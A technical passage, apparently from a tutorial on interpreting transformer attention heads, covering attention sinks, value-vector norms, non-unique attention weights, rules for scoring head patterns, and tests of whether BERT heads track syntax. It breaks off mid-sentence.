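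Models also learn sinks. Xu followed the three models through training and found no first-token heads in Pythia 1B or OLMo 1B at the earliest checkpoint, while the third model already had some at its earliest available one. In OLMo 1B, the share of first-token heads later rose from 7% to 70% between two neighbouring checkpoints, long after the induction heads had formed. None of the three models ever had a first-token head in its first two layers. But Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the sink label was the most common one in those layers of the smallest Pythia, so Xu's result for the early layers may depend on the model or the definition.

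Running the model on random tokens is a good way to check whether a stripe reflects the content of the text. Sinks persist on random tokens, which have no meaning or grammar for a head to follow, so a stripe that also persists is probably not about content. The check is also useful for stripes outside the first column. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) examined 11 model families and found weaker sinks on other tokens, which arise mostly in the middle layers and sometimes disappear a few layers later. An inspector could easily mistake one of these sinks for a key word.

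A stripe is not enough reason to discard a head, because a head can do little on most tokens and still be useful on the others. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* reports that removing any single head with a high first-token score barely changed the results of three models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. But removing many at once can greatly reduce accuracy. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted the connections that Pythia needs for a copying task and then removed those involving sink heads. Accuracy fell from 90% to 22% in the 160M model and from 96% to 77% in the 410M model, though removing the same number of random connections reduced it even more. In OLMo, where 78% of heads meet the 30-times rule, *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* found that the model relied on the heads with the first-token label for one task.

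### The size of what the head copies

A weight says how large a share of a token's value vector the head takes, but not how long that vector is. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore write the output of a head for token *i* as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$$

where *f*(*x*ⱼ) is the value vector of token *j* after the head's output matrix. They measure each token's contribution by the length of α*ᵢⱼ* *f*(*x*ⱼ). Suppose a head gives 0.8 of its attention to a separator whose vector has length 0.1, and 0.2 to a verb whose vector has length 2. The separator contributes 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and the verb contributes 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The verb's cell is a quarter as dark, but its contribution is five times as large.

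Kobayashi and colleagues applied this measure to BERT on the same Wikipedia passages that Clark and colleagues used. The large weights on separators, start markers and punctuation mostly produced small contributions. For the separator, weight and vector length had a correlation of −0.69, so the vector tended to be shorter where the weight was higher. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06. These results support the resting-place explanation without relying on gradients.

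The correction also matters for ordinary words. Within a single head, vector lengths typically varied by about 22% around their average, and in the most variable head they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. Common words had shorter vectors than rare ones but nearly the same average weights, so a map tends to overstate the contribution of a word like "the". In a German-to-English translation model, contributions were also more accurate than weights for matching words with their translations.

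*Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) describes an extreme case in a robot-control model. In layer 1, the heads gave the first token 0.780 of their attention on average, and all the language tokens together 0.112. But the first token's value vector had length 0.73, while the median for language tokens was 6.19. Multiplying attention by length gives about 0.57 for the first token and 0.69 for the language tokens, so their contributions appear similar in size even though the first token received about seven times as much attention. This comparison is rough because it combines averages and ignores the directions of the vectors.

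The measure of Kobayashi and colleagues uses the length of each token's vector, and its main omission is direction. Two tokens with long vectors that point in opposite directions both appear to contribute a lot, even though they cancel. A long vector may also point in a direction that later layers ignore. The measure is therefore better at showing that a token with a high attention weight contributes little than at proving that a token matters.

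It can also separate two kinds of sink that look identical on a map. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, distinguish a sink where a head rests from one that broadcasts, meaning that it sends the same information to many tokens. Their test for resting follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a sink receives at least 1 − ε of a token's attention, and no value vector is longer than *V*. The other tokens together can then contribute at most ε*V*. If the head's output is to be no longer than δ, the length of the sink's own vector must satisfy

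$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V}{1 - \varepsilon}$$

If a head puts 0.95 of its attention on the sink and the longest value vector has length 2, the head's output can stay within a length of 0.1 only if the sink's value vector is no longer than about 0.21. If the sink's vector is longer, the head is adding something. In a broadcast, the head adds nearly the same vector to every token that attends to the sink, scaled by that token's attention weight on the sink. A table of these additions, with one row per token, is therefore close to rank one, meaning that its rows are all nearly multiples of a single row.

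Fesser and colleagues found both kinds in DINOv2, an image model. Sinks in the early and middle layers mostly had value vectors less than a fifth as long as other tokens' vectors. Deeper layers had sinks with value vectors of normal length and additions close to rank one. Setting the value vectors of the first kind to zero changed little. But stopping tokens from attending to those sinks changed the model's representations considerably, because softmax then moves the weight to tokens whose value vectors are not small. Hiding a sink in a drawing and rescaling the remaining weights doesn't affect the model, but the drawing then shows a head that would behave quite differently.

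It is less clear how often language models use sinks to broadcast. *BOS Summary* (2026) contrasts work that treats the first token as a resting place for attention with work that finds information about the whole input there. Punctuation is also a doubtful case. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) notes that punctuation marks often gather information from the preceding text, and recommends looking for tokens with both a high weight and a short value vector. That seems a sensible rule for any stripe, and takes only one extra calculation per token.

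### What the attended position contains

An attention map labels each position with its word, but after the first layer the position's vector also contains information from other positions. This made it hard to interpret the HeadVis head that attended to "a" because of a country mentioned earlier.

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) estimated the extent of this mixing in BERT. They used gradients to measure how strongly the vector at each position responds to a small change in each input word, then expressed each response as a share of the total. The table gives the share of the position's own word and how often another word had a larger share.

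| BERT layer | Median share of the position's own word | Positions where another word has a larger share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

The texts had 58 tokens on average, so an equal division would give each word less than 2%. Even in the last layer, a position's own word therefore typically has several times an equal share. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map to recover the original word from the last layer's vector, and it picked the right token out of those in the text 93% of the time. Most of the information from other words came from nearby ones.

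These results are consistent, because a vector can identify its word and also contain much else. The label on a column therefore usually describes the position fairly well, but it doesn't show which part of the position's contents the head used. Attention from "mice" to "chased" in layer 8 could depend on the verb's meaning, its subject, or just the fact that it is a verb. Brunner and colleagues also warn against adding up the attention a position receives across layers, since the position contains a different mixture in each layer.

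One check is to keep the attending and attended words fixed and change the words around them. It is better to compare the head's pre-softmax score for the pair than the attention weight, because the weight also depends on the scores of the new words. If the pair's score changes a great deal, the head depends on more than the two words. The test doesn't show whether the context affected the attending token's query, the attended token's key, or both. This problem doesn't arise in the first layer, because attention has not yet mixed information between tokens.

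### Different weights with the same output

Even if a head reads exactly what the map suggests, its output may not depend on those particular weights. Brunner and colleagues proved that, for a long enough text, different weights could have produced exactly the same output. For example, suppose value vectors have only one entry, and three tokens have values of 1, 2 and 3. The head outputs 2 if it puts all its weight on the second token, but also if it splits its weight equally between the first and third.

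| Weights | First token (value 1) | Second token (value 2) | Third token (value 3) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One possible row | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| Another possible row | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2.0 |
| Effective attention for either row | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 2.0 |

The second token receives the most attention on one map and the least on the other. This difference doesn't affect the later layers, because they receive only the output, which is the same in both cases.

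Different attention weights can give the same output whenever a text has more than *d* + 1 tokens, where *d* is the length of the value vectors. In a text of *n* tokens, a change to a row of *n* weights must leave all *d* entries of the output the same, and it must sum to zero so that the weights still sum to 1. These are *d* + 1 conditions on *n* numbers, so there are at least *n* − *d* − 1 independent ways to change the row. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, which leaves at least 63 ways in a 128-token text. Softmax makes every weight greater than zero, so a small enough change of this kind never makes a weight negative.

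As a remedy, Brunner and colleagues proposed "effective attention", which removes the part of each row that does not affect the output. In BERT, this made the separator's peak in the middle layers disappear, which agrees with the gradients of Clark and colleagues and the vector lengths of Kobayashi and colleagues. But effective attention is also a flawed picture of where a head attends. In the example, both rows give the same effective weights, and the largest is on the third token, although neither row gave that token more weight than the first. The effective weights also sum to 0.86, not 1, and in other cases some are negative. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) makes this last objection and proposes "efficient attention", a correction that is also unique but keeps the weights in each row non-negative and summing to 1.

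A second reply, *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues, 2021), points out that Brunner and colleagues considered only the step that combines the value vectors. Any alternative weights would also have to come from queries and keys. If these each have 64 entries, the full table of scores for a 128-token text can have a rank of at most 64, so many tables of weights that would give the right output are impossible for the head to produce. The paper concludes that attention weights are more nearly unique than the original proof suggested, but still not guaranteed to be unique.

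Despite the proof, a statement such as "this head attends to the preceding token" still holds, because it describes the weights the head computed, and the map reports those correctly. It does not follow that a particular weight caused the output to come out as it did. This problem is part of the wider dispute over whether attention explains a model's output.

The simplest safeguard is to use short texts. When Brunner and colleagues compared ordinary and effective attention in BERT, the two were identical for texts of fewer than 64 tokens and differed more as texts grew longer. Most single sentences are much shorter than that, so the problem mainly affects maps of whole passages.

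## Turning a visual impression into a rule and scoring it

"This head attends to the preceding token" describes the few maps that someone has looked at. To test whether it holds for thousands of texts, the inspector has to state it precisely enough for a computer to check, then choose a score for how well a head fits it. The choices made in both steps can determine whether the same head counts as a clear example of the pattern or not at all.

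### The procedure of Li and colleagues

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2021) set out a full procedure in *Human Interpretation and Exploitation of Self-attention Patterns in Transformers*, the first version of their study of pattern discovery. That version covered one task, in which a BERT model reads a news article of up to 512 tokens and picks the sentences that best summarise it. The final version added a second task, in which a BERT model decides whether a new topic begins at a given point, using up to 128 tokens on each side.

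They began by ranking the heads by importance. For the summariser, the gradient-based estimate described earlier had a cosine similarity of 0.83 with the effect of removing each head (1 means the scores are proportional), while two other quick estimates reached 0.64 and 0.60. For each task, they had less than an hour to inspect 180 maps (three heads from each of the 12 layers, on five random validation texts), or under 20 seconds per map.

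In these maps they looked for patterns that they could write as a predicate. A candidate also had to occur consistently among the relevant tokens, and a human expert had to be able to see how it would help with the task. Experts judge this last criterion before any test, so it favours patterns that already make sense to people.

Three kinds of pattern passed:

- **Matching token:** a token attends to other occurrences of itself. In one article, "photo" attended mostly to the other places where "photo" appeared.
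- **Same sentence:** a token attends to tokens in its own sentence. In the summariser this was common in the middle and upper layers.
- **Preceding or following token:** a token attends to its direct neighbour on one side. These heads were in the lower layers.

Some of the important heads showed nothing that Li and colleagues could interpret. Those heads may follow no simple rule, or nobody may have thought of the right one. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019), a study of models that translate from English, describes a case of the second kind. One head in the first layer was far more important than its neighbours, although it seldom put much weight on any single token. It pointed to the rarest words in the sentence. In a model trained on film subtitles, excluding sentences made up only of very common words, it picked the rarest token in 66% of sentences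 and one of the two rarest in 83%. Word frequency isn't visible on a map, so an inspector could look at this head for a long time without seeing the rule.

To check that a pattern held beyond the five texts, Li and colleagues scored it on every head over the whole validation set (13,368 articles for the summariser). They kept the pattern if at least one head scored more than three standard deviations above the average head.

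The first version of the paper suggested using a t-test instead, with a significance level of 0.01, to check whether a head scores higher than the average head. With so many articles, that test is far too easy to pass because it can detect very small differences. If a head's score varied by 0.1 from article to article, an advantage of only 0.01 would be more than 11 standard errors from zero. The three-standard-deviation rule requires a large difference.

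But the procedure can miss common patterns. Suppose that some heads follow a rule perfectly and the rest don't follow it at all. If 14 of BERT's 144 heads follow it, each is 3.05 standard deviations above the mean, and the procedure keeps the pattern. If 15 do, each is only 2.93 above, and the procedure discards the pattern because too many heads have it. This example doesn't show how often the procedure keeps a pattern that arose by chance.

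### Computing global relevance by hand

The score that Li and colleagues use is called global relevance (GR). For one text *x* of |*x*| tokens, it is the average share of attention that falls on pairs satisfying the predicate *P*:

$$\text{gr}(x,P,h) = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \alpha^{h}_{ij}\,\mathbb{1}[P(x_i,x_j)]$$

Here α*ᵢⱼ* is the attention weight from token *i* to token *j* in head *h*, and the last symbol is 1 if the pair satisfies the rule and 0 otherwise. GR is the average of this expression over all texts.

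For the preceding-token rule, *P* is true when *j* = *i* − 1. The table applies this rule to a made-up head in a left-to-right model.

| Attending token | Weights on The, cat, chased, small, mice | Weight on the preceding token |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1.00 | 0 (there is none) |
| cat | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.90 |
| chased | 0.15, 0.80, 0.05 | 0.80 |
| small | 0.20, 0.05, 0.70, 0.05 | 0.70 |
| mice | 0.25, 0.05, 0.05, 0.60, 0.05 | 0.60 |

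The last column adds up to 3.00, and dividing by five tokens gives 0.60. If a second text of three tokens scored 0.50, GR would be 0.55, because each text counts equally in the average, however long it is. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* used a very similar score two years earlier, but it adds up the attention over all texts before dividing, which gives longer texts more weight.

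A perfect preceding-token head could score only 0.80 on this sentence, because the first token has nothing before it. On a long text the maximum is close to 1, but for other rules it can be very low even then. Suppose that direct objects make up 5% of a text's tokens. A head that gives 0.90 of its attention from every object to its verb then has a GR of only 0.045. That score looks like a failure, even though the head follows the rule whenever it applies.

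The remedy is to average over only the tokens to which the rule applies. Li and colleagues did something like this for matching tokens by considering only tokens that occur at least twice in a document. The inspector has to select the tokens based on the text, as they did, because any head will score high if the tokens where its attention doesn't fit the rule are dropped.

Small differences in a rule's wording also matter. Li and colleagues introduce the preceding-token rule as true if one token "appears before" the other, but they score only the token directly before. In a left-to-right model, a rule that accepted any earlier token would give nearly every head a score close to 1 on a long text, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Their matching-token formula, as printed, also counts a token's attention to itself, so a head that produces only the main diagonal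 would get a perfect score. This probably did little harm in BERT, where Clark and colleagues found that most heads put little attention on the current token. In a model where many heads attend mainly to the current token, the rule should exclude the token itself.

### What a head with no preference would score

A GR of 0.60 means little unless we know what a head would score by spreading its attention evenly. This baseline depends on the rule and the text. For the same-sentence rule, it is 0.05 on a text of 20 equal sentences, since each sentence holds a twentieth of the tokens, and 0.50 on a text of two equal sentences. A head that scores 0.45 puts far more attention within the same sentence than even attention would in the first text, but slightly less in the second.

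In a left-to-right model, the floor for the preceding-token rule also depends on where the token stands. The second token has two tokens to choose from, so even attention gives the preceding one 1/2. The third gives it 1/3, and so on. For a text of *n* tokens, the floor is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\dots+\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

This is about 0.06 for 64 tokens and 0.01 for 512. For the five-token sentence above it is 0.26, so the head's 0.60 was less impressive than it looked. Longer texts are therefore better for scoring, although their maps are harder to read.

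*Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* compares its scores for grammatical links with the share of all token pairs that have such a link. This is a reasonable check, but the share isn't quite the same as the score for even attention, because early rows have fewer cells and each of those cells gets more weight. In a 64-token triangular map, about 3% of the pairs are a token and its predecessor, while even attention puts 6% of its weight on them.

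The floor matters most for middling scores. In *Through the Bottleneck*, S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) scored the 192 heads of a small language model on 50 children's stories of 64 tokens, without correcting for the floor. Their top three preceding-token heads scored 0.971, 0.953 and 0.948, so a floor of 0.06 makes no difference there. But the five heads they call induction heads scored only 0.19 to 0.25. Simple stories often repeat words, and each repetition adds a position that counts as a hit. If the sixtieth token had occurred four times before, a head that spread its attention evenly would score 0.07 for it. The five heads probably still have a real preference, because they are all in one layer and no other layer showed a comparable signal on the same stories.

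Comparing heads on the same texts partly solves the problem, since they all share the same floor, but it doesn't help with comparing two rules, two sets of texts or two models. The three-standard-deviation rule of Li and colleagues benefits from this shared floor.

Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021) proposed a correction for such comparisons in *The heads hypothesis*. They call the set of tokens that a rule selects for a given token its sieve, and divide the average weight on the sieve by the average weight on all tokens. Since a row's weights sum to 1, this "sieve bias score" simplifies to

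$$\beta = \frac{\text{number of tokens in the text}}{\text{number of tokens in the sieve}} \times \text{attention on the sieve}$$

An even head scores 1 whatever the rule. For the same-sentence rule, 0.05 × 20 and 0.50 × 2 are both 1.

The formula suits BERT, where every token can attend to the whole text. In a left-to-right model, the first number has to be the number of tokens visible from that row. If the full length of a 64-token text were used instead, a head that spreads its attention evenly over the visible tokens would get an average preceding-token ratio of 3.7 instead of 1, which is above the threshold of 3 that Pande and colleagues use.

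They chose a threshold of 3 because the average ratio over all their heads and roles was about 2.8 and because they thought 3 was a sensible degree of preference. A head has a role if a statistical test over 1,000 texts shows, at the 0.05 level, that its mean ratio for that role is above 3. They point out that averages alone can mislead, because a few texts with very high ratios can pull up the mean.

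The test is of limited help in showing consistency because it tests the mean. Suppose that a head has a ratio of 1 in 900 texts and 30 in the other 100. Its mean is 3.9, which is more than three standard errors above 3, so the head passes even though it shows no preference in nine texts out of ten. A report should therefore also give the share of texts in which the ratio is high.

Pande and colleagues' *p*-values don't show that 3 is a better threshold than 2 or 5. The researchers were reassured that only 1.8% of the values fell between 0.05 and 0.95, so nearly every head clearly met the threshold or clearly missed it. But with 1,000 texts, most means would be clearly above or below almost any threshold.

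A ratio fixes the floor at 1, but its maximum varies. The ratio can reach 128 for the preceding-token rule on 128 tokens, whereas for the same-sentence rule its average over all tokens cannot exceed the number of sentences. With two sentences, the maximum is therefore 2, or slightly more if the text length includes BERT's special markers. Yet Pande and colleagues report heads with a same-sentence role on tasks where BERT reads a pair of sentences. They presumably counted tokens or sentences in a way the printed formula does not show.

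You can also express the score as a share of the distance from the floor to the ceiling. The three heads below are hypothetical.

| Rule and text | Floor | Ceiling | Score | Score ÷ floor | Share of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence, 2 equal sentences | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.8 | 0.80 |
| Same sentence, 20 equal sentences | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 3.0 | 0.11 |
| Preceding token, 64 tokens read left to right | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 5.1 | 0.26 |

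The first head ranks last by ratio, although 90% of its attention falls where the rule predicts. A high ratio shows that a head has some preference, but it takes a high share to show that the rule accounts for most of what the head does. It is safest to report the raw score and the floor so that readers can work out either measure.

### Which heads count as preceding-token heads

Even the simplest rule, that a head attends to a fixed relative position, has no standard cut-off. Clark and colleagues set it at half of the head's attention on average. Four BERT heads, in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8, exceed it. Voita and colleagues instead called a head positional if its largest weight falls on the same relative position at least 90% of the time.

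Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, extends the 30-times rule for first-token heads to other classes of head. The ratio is similar to the one Pande and colleagues use, but the thresholds are higher. A head needs a ratio of at least 50 to join an induction circuit and at least 100 to join a preceding-token circuit.

The table applies four of these cut-offs to made-up heads on a 128-token text in which every token can attend to all 128. Pande and colleagues define their local role by a window of nearby tokens, so the last column uses only their cut-off.

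| Weight on the preceding token | Average above 0.5 (Clark) | Largest weight in 90% of rows (Voita) | Ratio of 30 (Xu) | Ratio of 3 (Pande) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 in every row, with the rest spread thinly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.95 in six rows out of ten, 0 in the others | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 0.05 in every row, with 0.90 on the first token | No | No | No | Yes |

The first head has a weak but constant preference, and the second has a strong one that is often absent. The third is an attention sink with a slight lean towards the preceding token. Few people would call it a preceding-token head after looking at its map, but a ratio of 3 on 128 tokens requires only 0.023 of the attention, or 0.12 for a five-token window. Such low thresholds help explain why Pande and colleagues found that, on average over four tasks, only about 9% of BERT's heads had no role.

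The cut-offs of Clark and Voita may differ less in practice than the table suggests. Voita and colleagues report that the largest weight averaged more than 0.8 in each of their positional heads. If that weight fell on the neighbour in at least 90% of rows, the neighbour received at least 0.7 on average, so all of these heads would also pass Clark's test. Clark's four heads would not necessarily pass Voita's, because a head can average just above 0.5 on the neighbour while attending elsewhere in almost half of the rows.

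Another drawback of fixed ratios is that the attention weight needed to meet them falls as the text gets longer. By Xu's printed formula, a ratio of 30 requires a weight of 0.24 on a 128-token text but only 0.03 on a 1,024-token text. A count of heads above such a threshold therefore means little without the text length.

Very large ratios are also easy to misread. On Xu's 256-token texts, the printed formula can't give more than 255, since it multiplies the weight by the number of other positions. But the paper reports ratios of 27,776 and 81,792 for two preceding-token heads. Elsewhere the paper divides the weight by the attention that other positions actually received, and these two numbers must come from that version. The corresponding weights would then be about 0.991 and 0.997. The second ratio is almost three times the first, even though the two heads put nearly the same weight on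 the preceding token.

Xu's method normally uses only the last row of each map. As a check, Xu repeated the classification at five positions in a model with 124 million parameters. Seven of the nine preceding-token heads kept their label at all five, as did 11 of the 14 heads that attend to the current token. Roughly a fifth of these labels depended on which row was used. GR avoids this problem by using every row.

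The right cut-off depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to replace a head with a fixed rule needs the average to be high, while someone looking for heads that contribute to a behaviour may also care about a weak preference. In either case, inspectors should choose the cut-off before counting preceding-token heads, because otherwise they could pick whichever of the four gives the count they prefer.

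### When a rule stops being informative

A rule needs very little to count as a predicate. Even "any token" is one, and every head has a GR of 1 on it. An inspector could also use a list of every dark cell in the five texts they looked at, which would score close to 1 on those texts but wouldn't apply to anything in a new text. Between these extremes are rules such as "attends to the verb, except after a comma, except when the verb is an auxiliary", which a patient inspector can make fit most maps.

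*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) uses lists of token pairs to describe features in the outputs of GPT-2's attention heads, not the attention weights themselves. One feature in the first layer responds mostly to a single pair, "If" followed later by "then", which is a rule in the ordinary sense. But most features needed around 100 pairs for a good description, and adding more kept improving the fit. Features in later layers needed longer lists, which still fitted them less well.

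Many features also had exceptions, in which one token suppresses the response that another would produce. The paper illustrates this with a rule that a Canadian city followed by "speaks" promotes "English", unless the city is Montreal. This exception is informative because there is a reason for it outside the model. A list of 100 pairs with exceptions may be accurate enough to predict a feature well on new text without giving a reader any idea of what the feature is for.

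GR does not discourage broad rules, since accepting more pairs never lowers it. Dividing by the floor helps. Another remedy is to make the rule predict the whole map and penalise weight that it puts in the wrong place. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) do this in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*. Their score adds up the smaller of the predicted and actual weights in each cell, then divides by the sum of the larger ones. In the five-token example, suppose the rule predicts a weight of 1 on the preceding token, and on itself for the first token. The smaller weights sum to 4.0 and the larger ones to 6.0, so the score is 0.67. A rule that predicted a little weight everywhere would not score well on a head with sharp attention.

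Hayes and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, look for the patterns. Claude received a summary of the strongest weights in a head's maps, wrote a Python program to reproduce the maps from the text alone, and revised the program once after seeing where it did best and worst. The researchers then scored the programs on stories Claude had not seen. They also tried each program on every other head in the model under study. For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads, the best program was written for a different head.

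Some of this is unsurprising, because many programs do nearly the same thing and any of them could come first by a small margin. But switching to the best program raised the average score by 0.15 in GPT-2 and by 0.39 in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. A rule written after looking at a head's maps was often much worse than one already available. People probably make the same mistake, which is easy to check for by scoring each new rule on all heads and each head on all the rules written so far.

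The best programs scored an average of 69% on GPT-2 and 79% on Llama-3B, the largest model, well above the scores for random or uniform attention. But these averages partly reflect attention sinks. Programs that put most of their attention on the first token fit a substantial fraction of GPT-2's heads, and such a program can score highly while missing whatever else the head does.

To be informative, a rule should refer only to the text, never to the attention weights, and another person should be able to apply it without asking its author. It should select few enough token pairs that evenly spread attention scores low. The inspector should fix the rule before scoring it on new texts, and score any exception added later on further new texts, because each optional exception doubles the number of rules to choose the best from. Ten optional exceptions give 1,024 possible rules.

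An exception can also be a sign that the rule is wrong. The HeadVis head that linked "Knicks" to "Kidd" fits the rule "links teams to their players, except the Nets". That rule is a valid predicate, but the better explanation is that the head picks out what does not belong, which needs no exception.

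## Checking whether a head follows grammar or only position

To score a rule such as "an object attends to its verb", an inspector needs text with the objects and their verbs marked. Treebanks are collections of sentences in which linguists have linked every word except the main one to the single word it depends on, called its parent, and named the relation between the two. "The cat chased small mice" has four such links, because every word except "chased" has a parent.

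| Word | Parent | Relation | Position of the parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | cat | Determiner | One word to the right |
| cat | chased | Subject | One word to the right |
| chased | None | Main word | – |
| small | mice | Adjectival modifier | One word to the right |
| mice | chased | Direct object | Two words to the left |

A rule that always picks the next word would find three of these four parents without using any grammar. English often puts related words side by side, so a head that only attends to a neighbouring word can easily be mistaken for a syntactic head.

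### Scoring one head as a parser

Clark and colleagues tested all 144 heads of the smaller BERT on *Wall Street Journal* articles from the Penn Treebank. They joined word pieces into words. For each head, they then predicted that a word's grammatical parent was the word to which it gave the most weight, ignoring BERT's special markers. They also scored the opposite direction, where the parent attends to the dependent word.

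This accuracy differs from global relevance, which measures how much attention follows a rule. Suppose "mice" gives 0.80 of its attention to the separator, 0.12 to "chased" and less to every other word. The guess is "chased", which is right, but it adds only 0.12 to the sum used to calculate global relevance. An accurate head may therefore give little of its attention to the relation.

For comparison, Clark and colleagues found the best fixed offset for each relation, the distance at which the parent most often appears. For direct objects this is two words to the left, which finds the verb in "chased the mice" but not in "chased mice". The table gives some of their results in percent, and its last column is calculated from the two before it.

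| Relation | Best head | Head's accuracy | Best fixed offset | Share of the offset's misses that the head got right, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner ("the" in "the cat") | 8-11 | 94.3 | 51.7 | 88 |
| Direct object | 8-10 | 86.8 | 40.0 | 78 |
| Passive auxiliary ("was" in "was chased") | 4-10 | 82.5 | 40.5 | 71 |
| Subject | 8-2 | 58.5 | 45.5 | 24 |
| Adjectival modifier | 4-10 | 75.6 | 68.3 | 23 |
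| Noun modifier ("stock" in "stock market") | 4-10 | 70.4 | 70.2 | 1 |
| Verb particle ("up" in "gave up") | 6-7 | 99.1 | 91.4 | 90 |
| All relations | 7-6 | 34.5 | 26.3 | 11 |

Call the head's accuracy *h* and the offset's accuracy *b*. The words that the offset gets right can account for at most *b* of the head's right guesses. At least *h* − *b* must therefore come from the remaining words, which make up 1 − *b* of the total. So the head gets at least this share of them right:

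$$\frac{h-b}{1-b}$$

For direct objects, the bound is (0.868 − 0.400) / 0.600 = 0.78. No single distance can explain the behavior of heads 8-10 and 8-11. For noun modifiers, the bound is close to zero because a head that always attended to the next word would score almost the same as head 4-10. Someone who saw "stock" attend to "market" in many of head 4-10's maps might still call it a compound-noun head.

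Head 4-10 does more than attend to the next word, though. It is also the best head for adjectives, auxiliaries and passive auxiliaries, and the next word is the best fixed offset for all three. A head that always attended to the next word would score 68.3, 71.5 and 40.5 on them, while head 4-10 scored 75.6, 81.1 and 82.5. It is therefore worth scoring a head on several relations before dismissing it as positional.

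The particle head beats its offset baseline by only 7.7 points, but the largest possible gain was 8.6 points. Requiring a ten-point lead would exclude this head, even though it found at least nine in ten of the particles that the offset missed.

These scores also depend on the annotation. For possessives, head 7-6 picks out the "'s", while the treebank marks the word next to it. Clark and colleagues counted "'s" as correct, so the head scored 80.5% against a baseline of 47.7%. Choosing the best of 144 heads for each relation also inflates the scores somewhat.

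A more serious limit is that beating a fixed offset shows that a head does more than count words, but not that it follows grammar. A head that attended to the nearest preceding verb would find the parent of "mice" in both "chased mice" and "chased three very small mice", using only word class and distance. It would beat any fixed offset without distinguishing an object from another noun after the verb.

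### Coreference, and all heads together

Clark and colleagues used tougher baselines for coreference, where two expressions refer to the same thing, as "the cat" and "it" can. They checked whether the main word of an expression attended most to the main word of an earlier expression for the same thing. In head 5-4, it did so 65% of the time. Choosing the nearest earlier expression was right 27% of the time, and choosing the nearest one with the same main word was right 52% of the time. A system of four rules, which also compared number, gender and person, reached 69%.

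Comparing head 5-4 with the 52% baseline tests whether the head merely matches repeated words. For expressions that are neither pronouns nor names, such as "the company", the head scored 58% and word matching 40%, so the head probably does more than match repeated words. Clark and colleagues suggest that it can match synonyms. Four hand-written rules still did slightly better overall.

Since no single head parses whole sentences well, they also trained a small classifier, or probe, on the maps of all heads together. The simplest version learns two numbers for each head *k*, one for each direction of attention:

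$$p(i \text{ is the parent of } j) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_k w_k\,\alpha^k_{ij} + u_k\,\alpha^k_{ji}\Big)$$

This probe found 61% of parents. A second version, which lets the two numbers depend on the words involved, found 77%. It represents the words with GloVe, a ready-made table of word vectors. This second version found only 30% when BERT kept its trained word and position vectors but had random weights elsewhere.

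That gap of 47 points is measured against a weak baseline, since 30% is only slightly better than the 26% from always choosing the next word. A classifier that used GloVe and the distance between words, without attention maps, reached 58%. This is a better comparison because it allows for rules like "the nearest verb". The classifier with attention maps scored 19 points higher, which is good evidence that the maps as a whole contain grammatical information, though it doesn't show which heads contain it.

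### The same test on other models

Voita and colleagues scored the heads of their translation models in much the same way, using an automatic parser instead of a treebank. They called a head syntactic if its accuracy was at least 10% higher than that of always picking the most frequent relative position. In an English-to-Russian model, the best head for the link from object to verb scored 73%, compared with 41% for the position baseline. For the link from noun to adjective, the scores were 74% and 72%, so adjectives again made it hard to tell grammar from position. The definition doesn't specify whether the 10% is relative or in percentage points. This matters for adverbs, where the scores were 52% and 46%, because the head qualifies only if the 10% is relative.

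The score also depended on the training text. The best verb-to-subject head scored 45% in a model trained on data from the WMT translation competition and 77% in one trained on film subtitles. Voita and colleagues suspect that because subtitles often switch between "I", "you" and "she", the model has to track subjects to choose Russian verb endings. That is plausible, but two other differences could also have contributed to the gap. The subtitle sentences were a third as long, which left fewer wrong words to choose from, and the subtitle model trained on more than twice as many sentence pairs.

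*Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (Htut, Phang and colleagues, 2019) examined the 384 heads of the larger BERT, ignoring the direction of each link. The best head for objects scored 86.4%, against 40.5% for guessing by position alone and 12.9% for the best head of a BERT with random weights. For adjectives, the best head scored 84.0%, against 78.7% for position. The best object head in RoBERTa, a similar model trained for longer, scored 69.3%, so similar models may not have equally strong object heads.

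Htut and colleagues then looked for a head that could parse whole sentences. They built a maximum spanning tree from each map, which joins all the words into one tree with the largest possible total weight. These trees did little better than a chain that links each word to the next, even though the researchers gave the method the true main word of every sentence. They concluded that BERT has specialist heads but no head that works as a general parser.

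One of their smaller findings shows why the number of examples matters. Accuracy for clauses that serve as subjects rose from 48.1% to 63.0% after further training on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Every accuracy they report for this relation is a multiple of 1/27, so they apparently had only 27 examples, and the gain was four more correct answers.

The results of Lin, Tan and Frank (2019), in *Open Sesame*, look much less favourable. They generated sentences with a second noun between subject and verb, such as "the cat near the dog does sleep", and compared the verb's attention to the two noun phrases. Their confusion score is

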